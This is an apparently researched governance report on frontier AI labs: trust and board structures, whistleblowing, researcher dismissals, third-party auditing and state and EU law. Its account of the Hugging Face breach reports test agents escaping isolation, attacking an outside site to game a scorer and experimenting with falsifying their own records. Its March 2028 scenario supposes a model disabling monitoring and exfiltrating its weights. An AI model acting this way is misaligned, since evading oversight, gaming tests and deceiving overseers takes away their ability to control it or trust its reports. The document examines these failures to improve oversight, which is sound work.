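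Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. There are five places, and four people held them in October 2026:

- Neil Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

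Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, though they could still appoint directors who are.

Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, and the board would then have to overrule the chief executive. The model might already be on sale by then. But Anthropic does have to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

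A vacancy weakened the trust's position on the board that autumn. On 7 October, loops listed seven seats. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two, an investors' representative held one, and the trust controlled four but had left one empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so the trust's directors could not outvote him without another director's support. The trust could gain a majority by filling the seat.

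Anthropic's stock listing will give the founders much more formal power. Just before the listing, the company will issue one Class F share to a holding company owned by the seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

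The voting power of Anthropic's founders depends very little on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly 1.7 billion together. Lichtenberg reports that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies that there are about 17 billion shares in total and that the founders own about 10% of them. If they all give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still control 50.1% of the votes.

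This prevents shareholders who care only about returns from forcing Anthropic to move faster. It also makes the trust the main formal check on the founders, so it matters a lot whether anyone can remove it. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust, according to Fortune. loops found no such rule in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

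Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Anthropic will give employees other than the founders their own class of shares, which vote only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust would need the support of enough staff to win a serious dispute with the founders. OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in November 2023, so the trustees could not take that support for granted.

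| Who | What they can decide | What they can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | What to recommend to the company's leaders | Whether to release a model |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Whether to require more safeguards or halt a release | Who runs the company |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Who sits on the board of the business | Everyday business matters, which it leaves to managers |
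| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether to approve a model's risk report in normal cases | Changes to the safety framework without the board |
| Anthropic's board | Who is chief executive; changes to the framework, after consulting the trust | Who holds the seats that the trust fills |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Most seats on the board; whether to approve risk reports that rely heavily on rivals' risks | Strategy, daily management and ordinary shareholder votes |
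| Anthropic's founders, through Class F | Most shareholder votes; the remaining board seats | The trust's choice of directors |
| Anthropic's public shareholders | Ordinary votes when the founders are deadlocked | Anything that the founders agree to oppose |

### Where staff can take a concern

Most employees would first raise a concern with their manager, which doesn't help if the manager made the decision they object to, so companies also offer a hotline or name an official to receive complaints.

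In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer's own conduct could go to one or more directors. The company also promised to protect staff from retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage anyone from raising safety concerns in public. The route to the board matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer also helps approve models, and should not be the only person to hear a complaint about an approval.

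OpenAI published its own policy on raising concerns the same month, including an anonymous hotline. It had been under pressure since May 2024, when journalists revealed that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. In June, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and to let staff speak publicly until it existed.

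In a July 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI, among the developers it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing the policy lets employees and outsiders see who investigates reports and whether contractors are covered. Publishing how many reports a company received and how many led to a change would be even more useful.

Anonymous reporting offers less protection in a small team. If only five people know about a bad test result, a manager can probably guess who reported it. A company can also give another reason for dismissing that person, such as mishandling confidential information, and outsiders will have difficulty telling whether it is the real reason. A company's promise not to retaliate therefore protects staff better when the law backs it, as California's S.B. 53 does for some staff.

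Employees can also raise concerns publicly as a group, or resign. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed the petition Pacing the Frontier. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development. Signing a petition with hundreds of others is relatively safe, but the petition can't contain the confidential details that would show a particular test was unsafe.

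### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported warnings from two OpenAI employees. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to measure their capabilities or to keep them secure. Executives wanted faster testing so that the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the story.

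These employees had no trouble raising their concern with executives who could have acted on it, so a better hotline would not have helped unless it led to someone else. An independent risk team could have insisted on an answer to the technical question, and internal audit could have taken the matter to the board.

A power to stop releases might not have been enough either. The agents broke out while OpenAI was still testing them, so a committee that reviewed models only just before launch would have acted too late. Directors therefore also need to hear about safety problems during testing.

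Employees told The New York Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. This comes from 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the article, *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). A president has to care about launch dates as well as security, and a separate risk function is supposed to manage that conflict.

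Other accounts suggest that this lapse was one of several. Independent researchers said they had found flaws that exposed employees' messages, the company's code and users' chat logs, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their warnings. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

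The main exchange is well supported, because reporters saw the emails. It is less certain that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented the breach. It might only have produced more signals that nobody followed up, like the traffic that engineers noticed in May. Executives at a large company also receive many warnings, and journalists tend to report the ones that turned out to be right. But by this account the executives cited the schedule rather than disputing the security concern, and a schedule is a poor reason to dismiss such a concern.

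### The dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The company first said they had broken its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 9 October it called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details, Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

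The three gave their own account in an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Their explanations differ from person to person:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach. He said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job.
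- Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said that he had discussed this work with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she had asked for the access to be removed, that the IT department failed to do it, and that she reported the mistake within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

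They also denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had raised the subject with them.

The two accounts conflict most directly over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say the breach investigation was unprecedented and the company was still developing its policies during the work. Both sides could be partly right if OpenAI had a clear general rule on confidential information but had never explained how it applied to an evaluator the company had invited in. OpenAI could publish the relevant rules without revealing the information the researchers shared. The safety committee could also ask outside lawyers to review the dismissals, as OpenAI's new board did with Altman's.

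Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The public evidence doesn't establish this. The letter doesn't describe an internal complaint about a dangerous model that led to the dismissals, and most of it concerns contact with outsiders and access to information. A company also has a legitimate need to protect such information, since a leak could help someone steal a model.

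Even if OpenAI was justified, dismissing people without explaining which conduct broke the rules can make others more cautious than the rules require. The dismissed researchers, who had just lost their jobs and are not neutral, say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak and work as they did before. The effect they describe is plausible, because an engineer who isn't sure whether a conversation with an evaluator is allowed will probably avoid it.

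The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This will become more urgent if the company keeps Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Staff would then deal with evaluators every day and need to know what they can safely tell them.

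## Outside auditors and evaluators

How much access outsiders need depends on their task. Some test a model's capabilities, some check whether the company followed its own safety framework, and others investigate incidents. People often call all of this auditing, so a company can truthfully say that outsiders assessed its new model even if none of them examined how the company decided to release it.

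### Testing, checking and investigating

| Job | Access it needs | What it produces | Who can do it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's abilities | The model, ideally including a version without safeguards, and plenty of computing time | Test results and a judgement of how dangerous the model could be | METR; Apollo Research for deception; SecureBio for biology; government institutes |
| Checking whether a company followed its framework | Internal test records, notes of release decisions, incident reports, interviews with staff | An opinion on whether the company did what it promised, with any exceptions | Accounting and law firms for procedures; METR and a few others for the technical parts |
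| Investigating an incident | System logs, records of the models' reasoning, the staff involved and, if possible, the model | An account of what happened and why | Security firms for the break-in itself; METR and Redwood Research for the models' behaviour |

Most outside work on frontier models so far has been testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Contracts were nearly always confidential, and companies sometimes didn't name the evaluators they used. Perhaps a few hundred people outside the developers worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier models.

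Brundage works for AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits, and several of his co-authors work for evaluators, so they would gain from more demand for this work. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which reflects the developers' views, also describes a shortage of organisations that can do it rigorously and securely.

A good result in one area can hide a failure in another. A model might refuse every dangerous request in testing, but if the company stores its weights carelessly, a thief could steal them and run the model without the safeguards that the evaluators tested.

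### One engagement from scope to publication

Suppose a developer says its new model is just below the threshold at which it could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and asks an outside team to check this claim before release.

The developer and the outside team first agree on the scope. The Frontier Model Forum describes three options: the team can confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning, test the model with its own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Supplying expertise is useful, but it makes the team part of the developer's testing rather than a check on it. For a model this close to a threshold, the Forum suggests combining confirmation with independent methods. It also allows a company's own staff to do the independent tests if they are separate enough from the teams they are checking, although "third party" usually means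 someone outside the company.

The contract then settles how long the team has, who picks the methods, what the team may publish and who pays. The Forum says little about any of this. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms across the industry, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry. For example, a team that came to rerun biology tests might discover that the company's staff already use a more capable, untested version of the model.

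To rerun the tests, the team needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Like government testers, it also needs a version without safeguards. The Forum would give assessors only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues recommend deeper access under tight security, such as monitored laptops or a closed room on the developer's premises. A developer has good reason to worry about leaks, but it shouldn't decide alone what is necessary, because it may want to withhold the most revealing records. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should hold that against it.

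During testing, the team checks whether the developer's questions measure the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. It repeats the most important tests, tries some of its own and looks for signs that the model is doing badly on purpose. The Forum reports that repeating a test often reveals mistakes in the original, and that a slightly different prompt can change a model's behaviour in surprising ways. Correcting a mistake or changing a prompt could be enough to put this model over the threshold.

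The developer then reads a draft. It can correct errors and add evidence, and it may want to fix a problem before anyone else hears about it. Brundage and colleagues propose recording the developer's objections and the auditors' answers, so that readers can tell whether a change corrected an error or softened a conclusion.

The board and senior executives receive the full report, and the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The report should explain what the audit team examined, how confident the team is in its conclusion, and what would make that conclusion outdated. Connecting the model to new software could make the conclusion outdated, possibly within days of publication.

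The team's confidence depends largely on time and access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Time | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | The model, through the developer's interface, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
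| 2. Moderate | Months | Internal records, staff from several teams, the model with safeguards removed | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | Every model, process and decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | The same, plus checks on hardware and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

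They recommend at least the first level for every frontier developer and the second for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought the second level would be achievable by mid-2026 and the third possibly by early 2027. The cost estimates are loose, but for companies of this size the shortage of qualified people is a more serious obstacle than money. The six companies that promised to engage auditors by 31 December have not committed to any of these levels, so a few weeks of work with limited access could fulfil the promise.

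### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert revealed the activity on 19 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement two days later.

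OpenAI consulted the security firm CrowdStrike about the incident. It also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine why the agents behaved as they did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had just urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

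METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

- **People and time:** two METR staff and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six.
- **Scope:** OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had asked for one of these, on whether the test itself had contributed.
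- **Money:** METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.
- **Publication:** METR could describe the general terms of the work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information.

The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't question the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and barred even its own researchers from using it. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves either, though OpenAI gave them more data several times when they asked.

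METR found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved. Some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and took part anyway. They also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small experiments in doing so.

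The agents seem to have been trying mainly to pass the test. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Many already had the right answers but believed that an automatic scorer would reject them as illegitimate, so they attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check whether answers were legitimate.

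Other developers can use these findings to check their own tests for impossible tasks and for communication between agents. The findings are also more detailed than a company would probably have published alone. METR and Redwood's report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's technical account was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

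The investigators had six days and far more material than they could read. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A person needs about 50 hours to read one million tokens of English, so reading 1,300 records of that length would take more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore left most of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they tended to accept the attackers' point of view. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had done something plainly malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no lies but could not rule out that the model had misled it.

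The other main weakness was the investigation's narrow scope. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and after 13 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Both fell outside the agreed dates. The investigators also agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. METR's report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but a customer can't learn from it whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

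In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, several readers objected to the word "independent". One praised the investigators but argued that nobody should use the word when OpenAI could redact the text and withhold future access. Others replied that OpenAI had let the team return for more data, and that the result was much better than having only the company's version.

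METR reached its own conclusions and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to readers except where the report noted it. But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. One reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American air crashes. Airlines and manufacturers supply the board with facts and expertise, but they don't set its questions or edit its reports.

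### Who pays, who chooses and who edits

An evaluator that refuses a fee can still depend on the company it evaluates. METR needs developers to invite it in, and it acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage them from calling in outsiders after the next incident. It said this had affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. This unusually candid admission shows how an auditor can soften a report without anyone asking it to.

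Investigators also depend on what staff are willing to tell them. OpenAI later dismissed Korbak, METR's contact at the company, which will probably make employees more guarded with the next investigators.

Financial auditing has a long history of such conflicts. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors of public companies from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also required independent directors, instead of managers, to hire the auditor, and required the partners in charge of an audit to change every five years.

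AI companies could copy the change in who hires the auditor almost immediately. The White House Accord requires an independent board committee, which could choose the auditor, set the fee and receive the findings before managers do. But most of the companies must hire their auditors before the committee's first meeting is due, so managers may well have already chosen them.

A limit on how much an auditor depends on one client would be harder to copy. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often start to worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. If a specialist firm audited all six signatories of the accord for equal fees and had no other clients, each would provide about 17%. A big accounting firm would stay far below the limit but would have to bring in people who understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor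 could hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Other experts could own shares and still take part if they disclosed them, because so many people in the field are shareholders.

The best evidence for changing who pays auditors comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't isolate the effect of who pays. A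 second inspector can also recheck a chimney's emissions far more easily than a judgement about a model's intentions. Still, the results suggest that auditors are less honest when the companies they audit choose and pay them, and that other arrangements can work.

In AI, a levy on developers could pay for a similar fund. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk, but some currently exclude harm from AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend any one arrangement. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, but under the accord each company still hires its own auditor.

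The right to edit a report matters as much as who funds it. Companies need to be able to remove details that would help an attacker or reveal how they train their models. But one of OpenAI's redactions removed context about how the main model in the attack had been trained and used, which could have helped outsiders understand why it behaved as it did. Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration for such disputes. A neutral arbitrator could have read the passage and decided whether it should stay secret.

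### Who should oversee the auditors

The summary of Desai's article on the accord includes the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Outsiders can't check auditors' work by reading their reports, because they don't see the evidence behind them. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit overseer that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve the overseer's standards. They prefer private auditors under public supervision partly because governments struggle to hire enough specialists, and partly to avoid giving a single institution all the power over AI.

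Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies and can fine them or bar them from auditing those companies.

In June 2026, Google proposed a body with a broader role, a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), which would set standards for developers as well as oversee their audits (*A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, 2026). Walker (2026), Google's head of global affairs, presented it as a middle way between over-regulation and no regulation. The industry would pay for it. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board, and a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would supervise it. It could pay enough to attract AI experts, and its staff could get security clearances.

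At first, established audit firms would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own safety framework. Before releasing a significantly new model, developers would also have to declare that they had followed their frameworks. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, auditors could test models against them.

Google also wants three protections for companies. Auditors would work from a standard set of documents, companies could respond to problems before the report became final, and all final reports would go confidentially to the FARO.

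The Hugging Face incident, which became public a month later, is a useful test of this plan. An auditor reading a standard set of documents would probably not have found the agents' message board, because even the OpenAI leaders who handled an earlier security problem didn't know what it was. The declaration before release would not have applied, since OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. Google's first standards would also concentrate on hacking and on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and the plan covers models that act against their developers' wishes in much less detail. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues more generally that Google "is helping define what counts as an AI problem".

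Google could reply that a modest audit can start soon, and that auditors can't apply technical standards that nobody has written. Standard documents also make companies easier to compare and reduce the risk of leaks. These are fair reasons to begin with procedures, but they don't justify stopping auditors from asking for anything else.

The PCAOB's practice partly supports letting companies fix problems quietly. It keeps criticism of an accounting firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problem within a year, but it publishes the rest of each inspection report. Google's plan doesn't require anyone to publish even a summary of an audit, so customers and investors would have to trust the FARO to act on what it read.

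Another approach is to license competing private verification organisations, as the 2025 framework for private governance proposed. Developers could choose to join, and those that did would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. An early version of California's S.B. 813 would similarly have given developers a defence in some injury cases if a licensed body had certified the model.

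| Body | Who takes part | Who pays | Who supervises it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Nearly all brokerages that deal with the public, by law | Member firms | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Disciplinary decisions and brokers' records |
| PCAOB | Firms that audit public companies, by law | Mostly public companies | SEC, which also appoints its board | Most of each inspection report |
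| Google's FARO | Frontier developers, though Walker calls the audits voluntary | The AI industry | A federal department | No audit reports |
| Licensed private verifiers | Developers that choose to join | Probably the developers they certify | The government that licenses them | Who holds a certificate; more if the licence requires it |

Outside evaluators that compete for clients can become lenient to win business, as credit rating agencies did before the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks chose and paid the agencies, which gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed. The US government had officially recognised the main agencies, but this did little to prevent the lenient ratings.

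Supporters of licensing reply that a government could withdraw a verifier's licence if the companies it certified kept having accidents. This would work for common failures, such as leaks of customers' data, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could keep a clean record for years. Such carelessness does more harm when certification gives developers legal protection, because the people a certified model hurts may be unable to sue. Legislators could reduce this problem by cancelling the protection whenever a developer had misled its verifier.

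A single body like FINRA doesn't have to compete for members by being lenient, but it can get too close to them. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his fraud. Madoff had held senior posts in the industry's own regulatory bodies. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite repeated complaints, so direct government supervision would not necessarily have done better. Staying independent would be harder for an AI body, which might have six member companies, than for FINRA, which has thousands. Losing the support of two or three companies could cripple the AI body, unless the law required them to remain members and keep paying. A clear majority of independent directors on the board would also help, but Google's plan doesn't promise one.

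Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a version of this idea on 14 July, a plan for a standards body modelled on FINRA, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that the SEC would supervise the new body. It describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, though the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises a comparable body for the electricity grid under a 2005 law. Neither agency's powers cover AI models, so a body that could compel developers to join, open their records and pay fines would almost certainly need a new act of Congress.

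## Laws that bind frontier developers

Three American states and the European Union have laws for frontier developers. California's S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's S.B. 315 requires large developers to register from the same day and to publish safety frameworks from 2028. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the power to fine developers for breaching them was due to begin a year later.

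### Which companies the laws cover

The three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or basic calculations. This threshold is the total for all training, including later fine-tuning, although CSIS describes it as operations per second. A data centre that performs 10²⁰ operations a second would reach it in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

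Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a short report on it, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so the laws do little to enforce the duties of a well-funded laboratory with little revenue.

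The EU's strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and its AI Office can also designate a model below 10²⁵ that poses a systemic risk. CSIS cites a list by the research group Epoch AI that in May 2026 had three models above the American threshold and about fifteen between the EU and American thresholds. CSIS concludes that the state laws would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. The laws probably cover more companies than that, because developers rarely publish how much computing they used and outsiders have to estimate it.

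### What the laws require

The table draws on the text of S.B. 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amended RAISE Act from the New York State Senate, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (S.B. 315). The EU column combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to comply.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
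|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines due from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly | Same | Same | Code: adopt one and send it to the AI Office |
| Risk assessment | Summary with each new model; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks |
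| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days |
| Outside audit | None, but must say how far outsiders took part in assessments | Same | Every year | Act: none. Code: outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on serious risks | No protection in this Act | Protects staff who work on serious risks | Separate EU directive |
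| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The most important requirement in the state laws is probably that a large developer must comply with its own framework. The attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This makes the framework legally binding, but the company still writes it and can weaken it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's own policy is stricter about timing, since it requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

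None of the state laws sets a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back, or gives an official the power to block a release. The EU can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit. The auditor must have experience with the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. It is unclear whether free access to a developer's models, like the access METR used at OpenAI, would count as a financial interest. The developer can't make payment depend on the result, and must give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. These terms fill several gaps in the White House Accord, but the developer still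 chooses and pays the auditor. The audit also covers only whether the developer obeyed the law and followed its framework, not whether the framework was good enough.

California's whistleblower rules are strong for the people they cover. An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The company must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

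But "covered employees" are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so it probably wouldn't protect Korbak's conversations with METR. An older California law covers other staff who report a breach.

### When a developer discovers a serious incident

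Suppose it is March 2028, when all four sets of rules should apply. A large developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion sells a model that it also uses for its own programming. The developer's staff discover that the model has been disabling its monitoring software and falsifying the records. The model has also copied its own weights to a server outside the company, but nobody has been hurt.

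The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident" under the state laws. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and not in a test designed to provoke this.

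The copied weights alone would not count, because nobody was hurt. The deception would count if it showed a big enough increase in catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Suppose the model is good enough at hacking that the company's lawyers decide it does. These deadlines then begin:

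| Who must hear | Deadline | What starts the clock | Largest fine for a first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Concluding that there was an incident, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | $1 million |
| Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general | 72 hours | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | $1 million |
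| The EU's AI Office | 5 days under the Code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | Learning that the model was involved | $600 million |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovering the incident | $1 million |

If the company finds that someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states also require it to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

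If this company reported nothing, the three states could therefore fine it up to $3 million in total, which it earns in about 80 minutes. The states could seek more if it also lied about the incident or broke its own framework. The EU's maximum fine is 200 times as large. An executive who compared only the state fines with the embarrassment of reporting might well choose not to report the incident, although employees could still tell the attorney general.

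In New York and Illinois, the period for reporting an incident can start before managers accept that anything serious has happened, which removes one reason to delay an internal investigation. In California, it starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, so a company could more easily argue that it had seen odd signals but hadn't yet understood them.

The narrow definition also leaves out events that most people would consider serious. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and its known damage was far below $1 billion. Some of the agents experimented with falsifying their records. OpenAI might have had to report this as deception, but only if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and careful lawyers could disagree about whether it did.

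The public will learn little from these reports, because all three states exempt them from public records laws and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. California will publish the first in January 2027.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act gives developers of the most capable models four broad duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. Legislators left the details to the Code of Practice, a form of co-regulation, because generative AI was changing quickly.

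The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About a thousand companies, researchers, campaign groups and others took part, and developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. After three public drafts, the final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began.

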